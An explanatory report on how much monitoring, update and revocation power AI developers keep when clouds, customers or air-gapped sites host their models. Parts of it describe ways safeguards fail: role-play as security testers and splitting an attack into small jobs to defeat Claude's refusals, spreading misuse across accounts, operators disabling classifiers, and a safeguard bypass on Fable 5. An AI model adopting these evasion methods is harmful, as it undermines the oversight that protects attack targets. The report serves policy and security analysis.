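# Air-gapped and customer-hosted deployments of proprietary frontier AI models

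## What a developer controls when it runs the model, and when someone else does

A proprietary frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day, and the company that trained it, the developer, sells access to it without publishing it. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The developer guards the model's weights most closely. These are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone with a usable copy of them can run the model. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference.

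Most users send their text over the internet to a model running on machines that the developer administers. Some organisations cannot do this. A bank or hospital may have rules about where its records go, and many military and intelligence networks have no link to the internet. The model can instead run on machines that someone else administers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run other companies' models in their clouds, sometimes on reserved capacity, meaning computing power that one customer has to itself. Some customers run a licensed model in their own data centres. Government agencies run models on classified networks, as American agencies have done with Claude.

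Each of these arrangements has a developer, which trained the model and owns its weights; an operator, which administers the machines the model runs on; and a customer, the organisation whose staff or software use the model. The operator may be the developer, a cloud company, a contractor or the customer. A deployment is customer-hosted when the customer, or a contractor acting for it, controls the machines. It is air-gapped when the machines have no network connection to the internet or to the developer.

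A company that both develops and operates a model can monitor how people use it, change it at short notice and cut off anyone who abuses it. Much of this control comes from the safety stack, which consists of the filters, logs, human reviewers and classifiers outside the model's weights. A classifier is a smaller model that scores prompts or answers for misuse and may block them. When someone else runs the machines, how much of the safety stack remains depends on the arrangement.

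### A request on the developer's own service

An employee of a software firm might ask a model to find the weak points of a web server and write code that exploits them. Security testers and attackers both send requests like this every day.

Each request arrives with a login or access key that ties it to an account, and the account partly determines what the user may do. Under the tiers in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, individual subscribers can obtain only the Defense level of access, while an administrator at a firm on an Enterprise plan can assign any level by role. Anthropic prohibits some uses at every level, including extortion, the mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server until it fails.

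Anthropic also runs classifiers, which *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes as versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect one kind of violation. Several can monitor the same conversation at once. If a classifier flags a possible request for malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the text that the model reads before the user's message, to steer the answer. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops the model from answering at all. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (fragments of text) without using too much computing power or blocking too many harmless users, so the developer has to trade these goals off against each other.

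The model then answers the request or refuses it. It was trained to recognise and refuse attempts to write malicious code or plan harm. This trained refusal is the only protection on the request's route that is part of the weights.

According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs may contain prompts, answers and the scores that classifiers gave them. Customers with OpenAI's approval can have zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the logs. Even then, if a classifier flags an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review. OpenAI also reserves the right, after written notice, to make particular models ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer when it needs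 to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

Classifiers can miss misuse when a competent abuser spreads the work over many sessions and accounts, because each piece may look innocent. Anthropic gave this reason for keeping business customers' data for 30 days, a rule it introduced with its Fable 5 model. Regulated firms disliked the rule, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The logs will sit in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys if it wants. Anthropic's automated systems will analyse a rolling window of that traffic and send flags to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read the content. OpenAI's related system, Private Safety Processing, sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal instead of the data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention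 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Both designs are new, and the only evidence so far of how well they catch misuse is the companies' own claims.

The fifth step is human review. Software summarizes each interaction and examines the summaries together for account-level problems, and human reviewers look at what it finds. How much the reviewers add is hard to measure from outside, but Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud, lets some customers opt out of human review. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* warns that detection then "may be less accurate".

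The developer can act on what it finds by warning the user or closing the account. It can also add a new classifier, which applies to every customer's requests from then on. Anthropic pays outside researchers who report universal jailbreaks (prompts that broadly defeat its defences), and it contracts with firms that search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked login details. Because the developer runs the machines that serve the model, it can add a block soon after receiving a tip from a forum.

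### The same request behind an air gap

The same weights could instead run on a server in a government laboratory with no outside network connection, where an engineer types the same request about the web server.

The laboratory, as operator, controls logins instead of the developer. The engineer's name is in the laboratory's own directory, and the developer doesn't learn who is sending queries or that any have been sent. The laboratory also decides whether to set up tiers of access and what they are.

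The operator also controls the classifier, if there is one. Because the classifier is a separate program from the model, the developer must deliver it and the operator must run it, using some of the site's computing power. If the operator finds that it blocks legitimate work, they can raise its threshold or turn it off, unless something prevents this. Even if it stays on, it becomes outdated because it reflects what the developer knew about attacks when it was delivered.

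A customer-hosted model will most likely refuse the same requests it refuses on the public service, because training put the refusals into the weights and the weights are the same. This is the only safeguard that comes with the model. An operator with full access to the weights could weaken it by retraining them, and some vendors offer hardware protection for weights on other people's servers partly to prevent this.

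The log is now a file on the laboratory's disks. The operator decides whether to create it, how long to keep it and who reads it, and any human reviewer is a colleague of the user or a contractor. If the reviewer finds abuse, the laboratory, not the developer, can close the local account.

Some safeguards have no local substitute. Nobody compares this engineer's requests with those of other customers, because the other customers' logs are elsewhere. The developer still receives the tip from the forum, but it has no traffic from the laboratory to search for the same trick and cannot push a block to the laboratory's server.

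### Monitoring, update power and revocation

When someone else runs the model, the developer's losses are in monitoring, updates and revocation. Monitoring is the ability to learn how people use the model, in enough detail and soon enough to notice misuse or failure. Update power is the ability to replace or alter the running model or its safety stack. Revocation means ending a customer's ability to run the model, by technical means or by contract.

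When a customer runs the model, the developer can keep some controls without keeping others. In Anthropic's monitoring scheme for enterprise customers, the customer handles storage, Anthropic does the analysis, and the customer reads any flagged content. This scheme requires a connection. A network can also use a data diode to let data in but not out. *Data Diode*, from the American standards institute NIST, defines the term as a device in which data travels only in one direction. A developer could send new versions of a model through such a device for years without seeing any prompts.

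A developer's control over a model may be enforced by technology or only by contract, and the difference matters when the customer objects. On a hosted service, the developer can disable the customer's access key, and the next request fails. If the customer has a copy on its own disks, the developer can terminate the licence, but the model will keep working. If the customer keeps using it, the developer can sue for breach or refuse to supply the next version. Refusing has some force while models improve quickly, because an old copy loses its value, but it takes time to work and depends on the developer finding out about the breach.

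Developers also rely partly on contracts when they host the model themselves. A usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the model, covers their purposes as well as their words, and the text of a request often does not reveal its purpose. For example, a classifier that screens an engineer's question about a web server cannot determine who owns the server.

The fullest early treatment of these powers is by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It lists five kinds of measure that a developer can take after release:

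- restrict particular users;
- limit how often anyone can call the model;
- remove or filter capabilities;
- prohibit certain uses;
- shut the model down.

All five corrections require the developer, or another company upstream of the user, to still control access. O'Brien and colleagues call the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for models with published weights and leave such models out of their scheme. Partner companies that hold the weights under licence are a harder case. The paper advises developers to require these partners by contract to carry out corrections, which means relying on the partner's compliance instead of the developer's own technical control. It also gives a role to the cloud company, which can shut a model down by cutting off the machines, if law and technical permissions allow. The cloud company usually cannot make finer changes, such as removing one feature, because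 only the developer knows how.

Their paper predates the deployments discussed here and looks at control from the developer's side. Customers have their own reasons for wanting a copy that nobody else can change. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested whether models that make investment decisions treat founders differently by gender, origin and university, and repeated the test a year later. Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, the providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the access route that the audit used. The fourth kept its name, but its bias towards graduates of elite universities was about four fifths as strong as before. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, in documents that they could edit, and they missed their own deadline in both cases that Facchini could check. The developer's power to update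 the model is a defect for a bank that must show a regulator what its system does. An organisation that holds the weights can keep one version for as long as it likes, although that version's faults will remain too.

### Who runs the machines

The table shows the usual pattern for eight arrangements, though individual contracts depart from it. "Data flows out" refers to whether prompts, answers and usage records leave the customer's control, and whether they can reach the developer.

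| Arrangement | Who administers the machines | Whether data flows out | Who installs a new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's service | The developer | Yes, to the developer, which may store it briefly or not at all | The developer, when it chooses |
| Third-party cloud | The cloud company | Yes, to the cloud company; what reaches the developer depends on their agreement | Usually the cloud company, with files from the developer |
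| Reserved capacity | Usually the cloud company or the developer | As on the service to which the capacity belongs | The same company; the customer may have a say in the timing |
| Classified cloud region | Usually the cloud company, through cleared staff | Not to the internet; anything for the developer needs official release | Usually the cloud company, after it brings the files across the boundary |
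| Customer's data centre, with a connection | The customer or its contractor | Only as far as the customer allows | The customer or its contractor, with files from the developer |
| Air-gapped site | The customer, the vendor or a partner firm | Only if a person carries it out | Whoever administers the site, from files that someone carries in |
| Edge device (a phone, a vehicle, a small server in the field) | The owner or the maker of the device | Possibly, whenever the device connects | The owner or the maker, whenever the device connects |
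| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Not to the developer | Each holder, or nobody |

Whether a deployment is air-gapped and who operates it are separate questions, though people often conflate them. "Air-gapped" means that the system has no connection to outside networks, while "customer-operated" means that the customer has administrator access. NIST's definition of a private cloud makes a similar distinction for cloud computing. A cloud that serves one organisation may be owned, managed and operated by that organisation or by a third party, and it may be on or off the organisation's premises.

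Google Distributed Cloud comes in a connected version and an air-gapped version, which Google says needs no link to its own cloud. The customer does not have to run the air-gapped version, because Google or a "trusted partner" can manage it instead. Telindus' *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes how three companies divide the work in Luxembourg. Google supplies the hardware and software, LuxConnect provides the data centres, and Telindus, a local technology firm, installs, controls and updates the system. The organisations that use it are on an isolated network and operate only their own applications. It is also common for a customer to operate a model without an air gap, by running licensed weights on its own servers in a building with an ordinary internet connection.

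The vendor of an air-gapped system may still have staff in the room, holding security clearances and following the customer's rules, and they may be able to change the system even though their head office cannot. Data can also cross the gap. The American government's glossary for national security systems, which USC's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms from CISA* (2020) reproduces, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and exchange data only manually, under human control. A courier with a disk can bring in a new model and, if the customer agrees, take out a sample of logs, though the air gap makes both transfers slow. Because the definition concerns a pair of systems, a site can be cut off from the internet and still belong to a large classified network with many thousands of users.

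### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an attack that the company's monitoring caught. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service and traced it to a group that it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude, and used it to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

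The attackers got past Claude's training by claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the operation into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, so that each job looked ordinary by itself and Claude never saw the plan. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The attackers approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. At its peak the system made thousands of requests, several every second.

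Anthropic detected the group from this pace and persistence, not from any single request. It spent the next ten days mapping the campaign. It closed accounts as it identified them, told the affected organisations where appropriate and passed information to the authorities. Afterwards it improved the classifiers that look for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Anthropic used every control described for the hosted request, and it needed nobody's permission to do so.

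The case has limits as evidence. The account comes from Anthropic, which named no victims, so outsiders cannot check the numbers. Anthropic detected the attackers after they had broken into several targets. A developer also sees only its own service, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not see what the group did with other models.

If the same campaign had been run on a customer-hosted copy with an internet connection, the trained refusals would have failed in the same way, since role-play and splitting the work into small jobs defeat them wherever the weights are. The pattern of requests would have been in the operator's log, and stopping the campaign would have depended on whether the operator had software to look for such patterns and staff to act on them. If the operator had been the attacker, there would have been no one to catch it.

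This attack makes little sense on an air-gapped network, because the model cannot reach outside targets. The users are usually vetted employees whom the site can identify by name, unlike the holders of the accounts Anthropic closed. The worrying cases there are an insider who uses the model to search for material they aren't authorised to read, a model that misbehaves while working on sensitive systems, and a customer whose official use of the model breaks the developer's terms. In the last case, any report of the misuse would have to come from the customer committing it.

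### What delay costs

Even where everyone behaves well, a developer without a connection repairs faults late, and simple arithmetic gives a sense of the cost:

harmful outputs before a fix = requests per day × failure rate × days to detect, approve and install

A hypothetical model receives 1,000,000 requests a day and gives a harmful answer to one in 100,000, or ten a day. If the developer runs the model and needs one day to notice the fault, approve a correction and install it, the model gives ten harmful answers before it is fixed. At a closed site, a report has to leave the site, a security office has to approve the new files and an administrator has to install them. If the same correction therefore takes 60 days, the model gives 600 harmful answers.

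Closed sites are usually small, which works in their favour under this formula. A site with 20,000 requests a day and the same failure rate produces one harmful answer every five days, or 12 over a 60-day delay, about as many as the large service produces in one day. By this count, an air gap at modest scale may add little harm, but a 60-day delay on a system that serves a whole defence ministry could add much more.

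Two assumptions make the slow case look better than it is. The first is that the failure rate stays constant. If users discover on the tenth day how to trigger the fault at will, and the rate on the large system rises tenfold, the 60-day total is 5,100 instead of 600. A developer that needed only one day to fix the fault would already have done so. The second assumption is that all failures are equally serious. Counting failures is a fair measure for most faults, but a single answer that gave real help with a biological weapon would matter more than thousands of rude or mistaken ones.

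The measures that O'Brien and colleagues list act on different terms of the formula. A rate limit reduces the number of requests, an output filter lowers the failure rate, and a shutdown immediately stops the count from rising. A developer that controls the machines can apply any of these within hours as a stopgap while engineers work on a proper fix. Behind an air gap, only the operator can apply them, and only once it knows that something is wrong.

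Detection is also harder for a small site on its own. Suppose an analyst needs ten examples before a fault stands out from the noise. If the service with a million requests a day produces ten in one day, the site with 20,000 would take 50 days, and its analyst can't see anyone else's logs. A developer that has met the fault on its own service can send the site a warning and a correction on the second day, leaving only the delay while the site approves and installs the correction.

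## Third-party clouds and reserved capacity: Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry

A company that already keeps its records with a cloud provider often wants to use a frontier model there too, under its existing contracts and security approvals. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from many developers through its Bedrock service, and Microsoft does the same in its Azure cloud through Foundry. The customer logs in with its cloud account and pays the cloud company, regardless of who trained the model. Billing alone does not determine who runs the inference, who sees the prompts or who can stop the service, and the answers can differ between two ways of buying the same model from the same cloud.

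### Amazon Bedrock

AWS itself runs inference on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world) has one Model Deployment Account per developer, and the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. The developer delivers its model to AWS, and AWS copies the developer's inference and training software into the account, which the developer cannot enter. AWS says developers therefore have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and answers.

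To change its model on Bedrock, a developer therefore has to give AWS a new version, and it can learn how people use the model only from what AWS shares. At the start of June 2026, AWS shared very little. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* as it then stood, classifiers scored prompts and answers for harmful content, and AWS looked for repeated violations of its own rules or the developer's. No person read the text, and AWS did not store it. AWS could share the classifier metrics with developers, so a developer might have learned that flagged requests were rising but could not have read them.

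Those terms changed on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking skills that it sold to the public behind unusually strict classifiers. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those classifiers, went to a small group of vetted customers. To use Fable 5 on Bedrock, customers had to turn on a setting that let AWS keep their prompts and answers and share them with Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention and human review. AWS warned that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". But in a shorter announcement the same day, AWS (2026) told customers that Bedrock keeps their data within AWS infrastructure.

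AWS could introduce this data sharing without changing its description of the deployment accounts. The accounts prevented Anthropic from accessing them, but AWS could always send data out, and customers had relied on its policy not to do so. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) quotes the security researcher Chris Farris, who argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and developers. A user who handled health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the contract that American law requires of firms that process patients' records. The data-sharing setting went live in the same minute as the model, with no warning to security teams. AWS also recorded changes to the setting in a different event log from Bedrock's usual one, so a firm's existing alarms could miss an employee switching it on.

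AWS has since replaced the arrangement. AWS's *Data retention* states that Bedrock does not currently share content with developers, even for customers who still have the old setting turned on. Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2, require a setting under which AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may read them. Anthropic still makes human review a condition of access, but AWS does the reviewing. Customers that forbid retention get an error when they call these models. AWS retains nothing for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the setting.

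AWS's two current descriptions of this review do not quite match. One says AWS may review the data "on any request". The other, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, says automated systems analyse all Fable traffic and only what a classifier flags may go to a human reviewer. The difference matters to a bank that has to tell its regulator who can read its prompts.

Anthropic has kept some influence over who is exempt from these rules. AWS decides requests for zero retention account by account and model by model, "in coordination with the model provider", and for Claude it approves customers who qualify for Anthropic's enterprise monitoring scheme. Those customers have zero retention on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. After that AWS will retain their traffic too, though it plans to let them supply the storage and the encryption keys. For OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the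 traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically.

The drawback of the change is weaker detection of misuse. AWS is now responsible for finding misuse spread across many accounts on Bedrock, which is the purpose of Anthropic's 30-day rule. Each company sees the traffic on its own service, so neither would see the whole pattern if an attacker split an operation between the two. AWS's description of its monitoring also no longer includes the sentence that let it share classifier metrics with developers. Neither page gives figures on how much misuse AWS finds.

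AWS can also block a customer. If its systems detect a possible violation of its own terms or the developer's, it can email the address on the account to ask for an explanation. It may suspend the customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the terms or does not reply. The documentation describes no way for a developer to cut off a single Bedrock customer directly.

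### OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in Azure similarly. It promises that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI and that the hosted models do not interact with any service OpenAI runs. These promises cover customers' data, but Microsoft does not say in its description of data handling whether OpenAI can access the copies of its weights in Azure. AWS, by contrast, says that developers cannot access the accounts that hold their models.

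Microsoft's filters score each prompt and answer and block content above a set threshold. A separate system looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of Microsoft's terms. When it finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers, which an AI model reviews by default and a person reviews if necessary. The human reviewers are Microsoft employees, who retrieve individual records by request number, from secured workstations, after a team manager approves the access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

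Some customers can have human review turned off. They must be what Microsoft calls "managed" customers, meet extra eligibility criteria, and apply. Once Microsoft approves them, it stops storing their prompts for abuse monitoring, and its staff stop reading them. An AI model may still review each prompt and answer as it comes. If Microsoft detects severe or recurring abuse this way, it can slow or suspend the customer's access, and it may ask the customer to accept human review again to avoid further limits. Microsoft describes no role for OpenAI in these decisions.

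An approved customer's administrator can check whether storage for abuse monitoring is off by looking up the ContentLogging property in the Azure subscription. The property appears with the value "false" only when storage is off. This check catches paperwork mistakes, such as approval for the wrong subscription, but it relies on Microsoft's report of its own configuration. The customer cannot independently see what Microsoft stores.

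The two clouds also differ in where they store retained data. Azure customers can let Microsoft process requests in any country where it runs the model, but Microsoft still keeps abuse-monitoring records in the customer's chosen geography. Bedrock customers can let AWS spread requests across regions, and AWS stores retained prompts in whichever region processed them.

### Services that the developer runs on a partner's cloud

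A customer who buys Claude through Microsoft Foundry deals with a different operator, Anthropic itself. Anthropic operates the inference and is the data processor, meaning it handles data on the customer's behalf, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Customers can choose between two versions, which Tech Wire Asia (2026) describes using Microsoft's documentation. In the Azure-hosted version, Microsoft's infrastructure receives the request and runs the model on its processors. In the Anthropic-hosted version, Anthropic's infrastructure does this, and the data may leave Azure. Anthropic is the seller and operator in both.

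In the Azure-hosted version, Microsoft provides the machines and Anthropic provides the service, two roles that one company usually fills. Monitoring depends more on who provides the service. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's automatic safeguards can flag content for its Trust and Safety team to review, so some customer data can leave Azure even when Azure hosts the model. At the time, Microsoft also offered no European data zone for Claude, which would have kept processing inside the European Union. A practitioner who works with Dutch financial firms wrote on Reddit that one large bank would not allow Claude through Foundry for this kind of reason. This is a single anonymous comment, but it is consistent with the complaints about Bedrock in June.

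Amazon's cloud also has a developer-run version, Claude Platform on AWS. It uses the customer's AWS login and billing, but Anthropic operates it and provides the same platform it sells directly. If a firm chooses it over Bedrock, Anthropic rather than Amazon monitors its use, although both services appear under AWS in the firm's accounts.

| Service | Who runs the inference | Whether prompts reach the developer |
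|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | AWS | No under current terms; yes when it launched |
| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | AWS | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Yes |
| OpenAI's models in Foundry | Microsoft | No |
| Claude in Foundry, Azure-hosted | Anthropic, on Microsoft's infrastructure | Flagged content can |
| Claude in Foundry, Anthropic-hosted | Anthropic | Yes |

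### Reserved capacity

Heavy users can reserve capacity instead of paying per request. They usually buy a guaranteed processing rate for a named model, measured in tokens per minute, over a fixed term. They pay for that rate whether or not they use it, and in return their requests do not slow down when demand is high. The contract does not give them the model's weights or administrator access to the machines.

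Suppose a bank reserves enough capacity on Bedrock for Fable 5 to process 600,000 tokens a minute, and its average request uses 3,000. It can send 200 requests a minute, or 288,000 a day. If it runs at that rate around the clock, AWS will hold about 8.6 million of its requests at any time under the 30-day rule. AWS would hold the same records if the bank sent this traffic without reserving capacity.

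How a customer pays for computing power does not affect what AWS retains. AWS uses the customer's project setting if there is one, then the account setting, and otherwise the model's default. It then compares the result with the minimum that the model requires. Microsoft similarly ties its exemption from human review to an approved subscription. A large customer might negotiate reserved machines and lighter monitoring in the same contract, but the lighter monitoring would need its own clause.

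Reserved capacity also gives only limited protection against changes to the model. Each version on Bedrock has its own identifier, so a customer using Fable 5 does not receive Fable 5.1 without asking for it, but other things that affect the answers can still change. At launch, when a prompt to Fable 5 touched on dangerous areas of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead, and AWS charged Opus prices. Three weeks later Anthropic introduced a new classifier, which flagged harmless coding requests more often. If a bank had tested Fable 5 in its first three days on sale, a different model would have answered some of the same requests in July, under the same name.

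The customer also cannot stop the developer from retiring a model version, as happened to models in Facchini's audit. A reservation can oblige the cloud company to keep processors available, but they are of little use to a customer whose software depends on a retired model.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Three days after Fable 5 launched, a US government order tested whether a developer can withdraw a model from its partners' clouds. Anthropic received the export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026. It ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Fortune (2026) described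 it as the first time the government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

The order did not name American users, but Anthropic cut them off too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time. Verification was even harder on Bedrock, because the customer accounts belong to AWS and a single account may serve thousands of a firm's employees in several countries.

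Amazon researchers had triggered the order by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and objected that a narrow flaw should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company was defending its own product, and its claims bear on whether the order was wise, not on whether Anthropic could carry it out.

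Access to Fable 5 through Bedrock ended the same day. Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried AWS's announcement that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), on a site that collects outage notices, reproduces a nearly identical service notice and lists Bedrock's Northern Virginia region as affected. Neither notice makes an exception for customers with reserved capacity. Vercel, a web-hosting company that resells access to many developers' models through its AI Gateway, then suspended Fable 5 for all its users, according to its *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*.

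The evidence is less direct for Microsoft's and Google's clouds. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it would "re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible", which implies that access had stopped on all three. Anthropic operates the service in Foundry and could presumably end it without asking Microsoft. It had to ask AWS to end access on Bedrock, because AWS alone controls the accounts in which the model runs.

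On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of approved American organisations, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on both models, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, and that day Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a developer's test, found that Bedrock was answering requests to the model again.

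That quick return suggests that AWS had blocked access and left the files where they were. Neither company mentioned deleting the copies, and the order concerned access. Anthropic could not have inspected the deployment accounts to see what AWS did with the copies. It could confirm that the service was off by sending a request as an ordinary customer, but this check works only for models that are normally reachable from outside.

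The episode is evidence only of how revocation works in an easy case. The operator was a large American company with a business relationship to protect, a legal order backed the request, and the company's own researchers had raised the alarm. A single instruction to the operator closed the model to every Bedrock customer at once. If those customers had held their own copies, Anthropic would have needed each of them to act, including foreign firms that had paid for the model and had no complaint about it. The suspension does not show how many would have complied, or how quickly.

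## Gemini in customers' own data centres

Amazon could switch off Claude Fable 5 for every Bedrock customer because the model ran in accounts that Amazon controlled. Google sells a service that puts Gemini in the customer's own data centre instead. Google is both the developer and the cloud company, and how much control it keeps depends mainly on whether the site has an internet connection.

The service runs on Google Distributed Cloud, which reproduces parts of Google's public cloud on a customer's premises and comes in connected and air-gapped versions. Google announced on 9 April 2025 that Gemini would come to the platform (Shirodkar, 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*). TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model that organisations could run on their own premises. At the time, Anthropic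 and OpenAI offered no such option for their latest models.

On 27 August 2025 Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud and announced a preview on the connected version, as SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported. The first models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, running on Nvidia processors. The early customers were three Singaporean public bodies (the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech Singapore, and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency), the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, and the firm Liquid C2.

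Shirodkar also wrote that the air-gapped product had authorisation for the American government's Secret and Top Secret work. That authorisation is for the platform, and he named no agency using Gemini on it. He was also unclear about timing, because he described Gemini as already available on the product but gave the third quarter of 2025 as the start of its public preview.

### The connected version

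Each connected deployment of Gemini runs on one Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors, which the customer buys from Dell to Google's exact parts list. A Google technician installs the software on site. The customer then maintains the hardware, while Google "supplies, deploys, and manages" the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The model runs inside confidential virtual machines, which encrypt their memory so that the server's owner should not be able to read it.

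The server needs a constant internet connection. Google Cloud's *Installation requirements* lists the traffic to Google that the customer's firewall must allow. This traffic includes management commands, model downloads and attestation, in which the hardware sends a signed report of the software it is running.

Google Cloud also lists the measurements that the server exports to the customer's project in Google's public cloud. They cover successful requests, unique users, input and output tokens, response times, and the temperature and power draw of the graphics processors. None contains prompt text. Logging is always on, but Google does not specify on this page what the logs record.

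Anthropic noticed the 2025 espionage campaign from the pace and persistence of its requests. Google could in principle spot a similar burst in these figures, but it could not tell from them what the requests were about. Google could also learn little about individuals from the figures. It lists missing support for user identity as a known issue in the preview's release notes, so customers have to use service accounts, which are logins for programs rather than people. The customer's own software must record which employee sent a request.

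The firewall list also includes a "recitation check service". Google does not explain it there, but the name suggests that it checks whether an answer copies long passages of existing text. If so, the server may have to send Google the answer or something derived from it. Google promises in its overview that customers can keep all their data on their premises, so a customer with strict data rules would need to know what this service receives.

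New models arrive as downloads over the same connection. The customer's administrator chooses one from Google's list and deploys or removes it with the commands in Google Cloud's *Create and manage endpoints*. A customer can therefore decline to deploy a newer Gemini, but cannot obtain a version that Google has stopped offering. The guide does not cover who approves patches to the surrounding software, or whether Google can change the files behind a name such as "gemini-2.5-flash" after deployment.

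Google documents the filters in less detail. On the hosted service, Google Cloud applies some filters that customers cannot configure and lets them set thresholds for others. SiliconANGLE reported that the on-site release had built-in tools for detecting harmful content and enforcing policies, but did not say whether these were the same filters. No command in the endpoint guide alters a filter, and Google's sample requests contain no safety settings. The filters probably run inside the confidential virtual machines, where only Google could change them, but Google does not confirm this in its installation or endpoint guides.

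Google's strongest power over a connected server comes from a security feature. The server and Google exchange a regular signal, or heartbeat, to confirm that the software is genuine. Google Cloud states that if the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google does not present this as a way to end a licence, and the endpoint guide does not describe what happens when a licence ends. But Google could presumably stop the model on any connected server in about half an hour by not answering the heartbeat, without the outside help that Anthropic would need on Bedrock.

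This makes the service less reliable. If a site loses its internet connection for six hours, its users lose Gemini for about five and a half hours, even though the model is in the same building. Google markets Distributed Cloud partly for "survivability", but this service can't keep running through a long outage.

The connected version was still a preview nearly a year after its launch, so Google may change these arrangements. As of 17 July 2026, Google Cloud's *Order Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API* limited the preview to customers in 15 countries. They could use it for evaluation and testing but not in production, and could not show its output to third parties. Singapore was not among the 15 countries, which suggests that the Singaporean agencies run the air-gapped version.

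### The air-gapped version

An air-gapped site can't exchange heartbeat signals with Google, and according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*, the system can stay disconnected "in perpetuity". Google supplies the hardware, which ranges from full data-centre racks to rugged portable machines for field use. Google or a partner can operate the system, as Telindus does in Luxembourg, and Google has a programme for firms that want to run the platform as a managed service.

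Without a connection, no usage figures reach Google automatically. The bill is calculated on site, and the customer's usage does not appear in Google's online console. But Google charges for the services and capacity used, so someone presumably reports the totals to it. Those totals could show how much a ministry uses the system, but not what the ministry uses it for.

SiliconANGLE reported that customers get audit logs and detailed access controls. In April 2026 Google announced a gateway for on-site models that traces and logs every request (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*).

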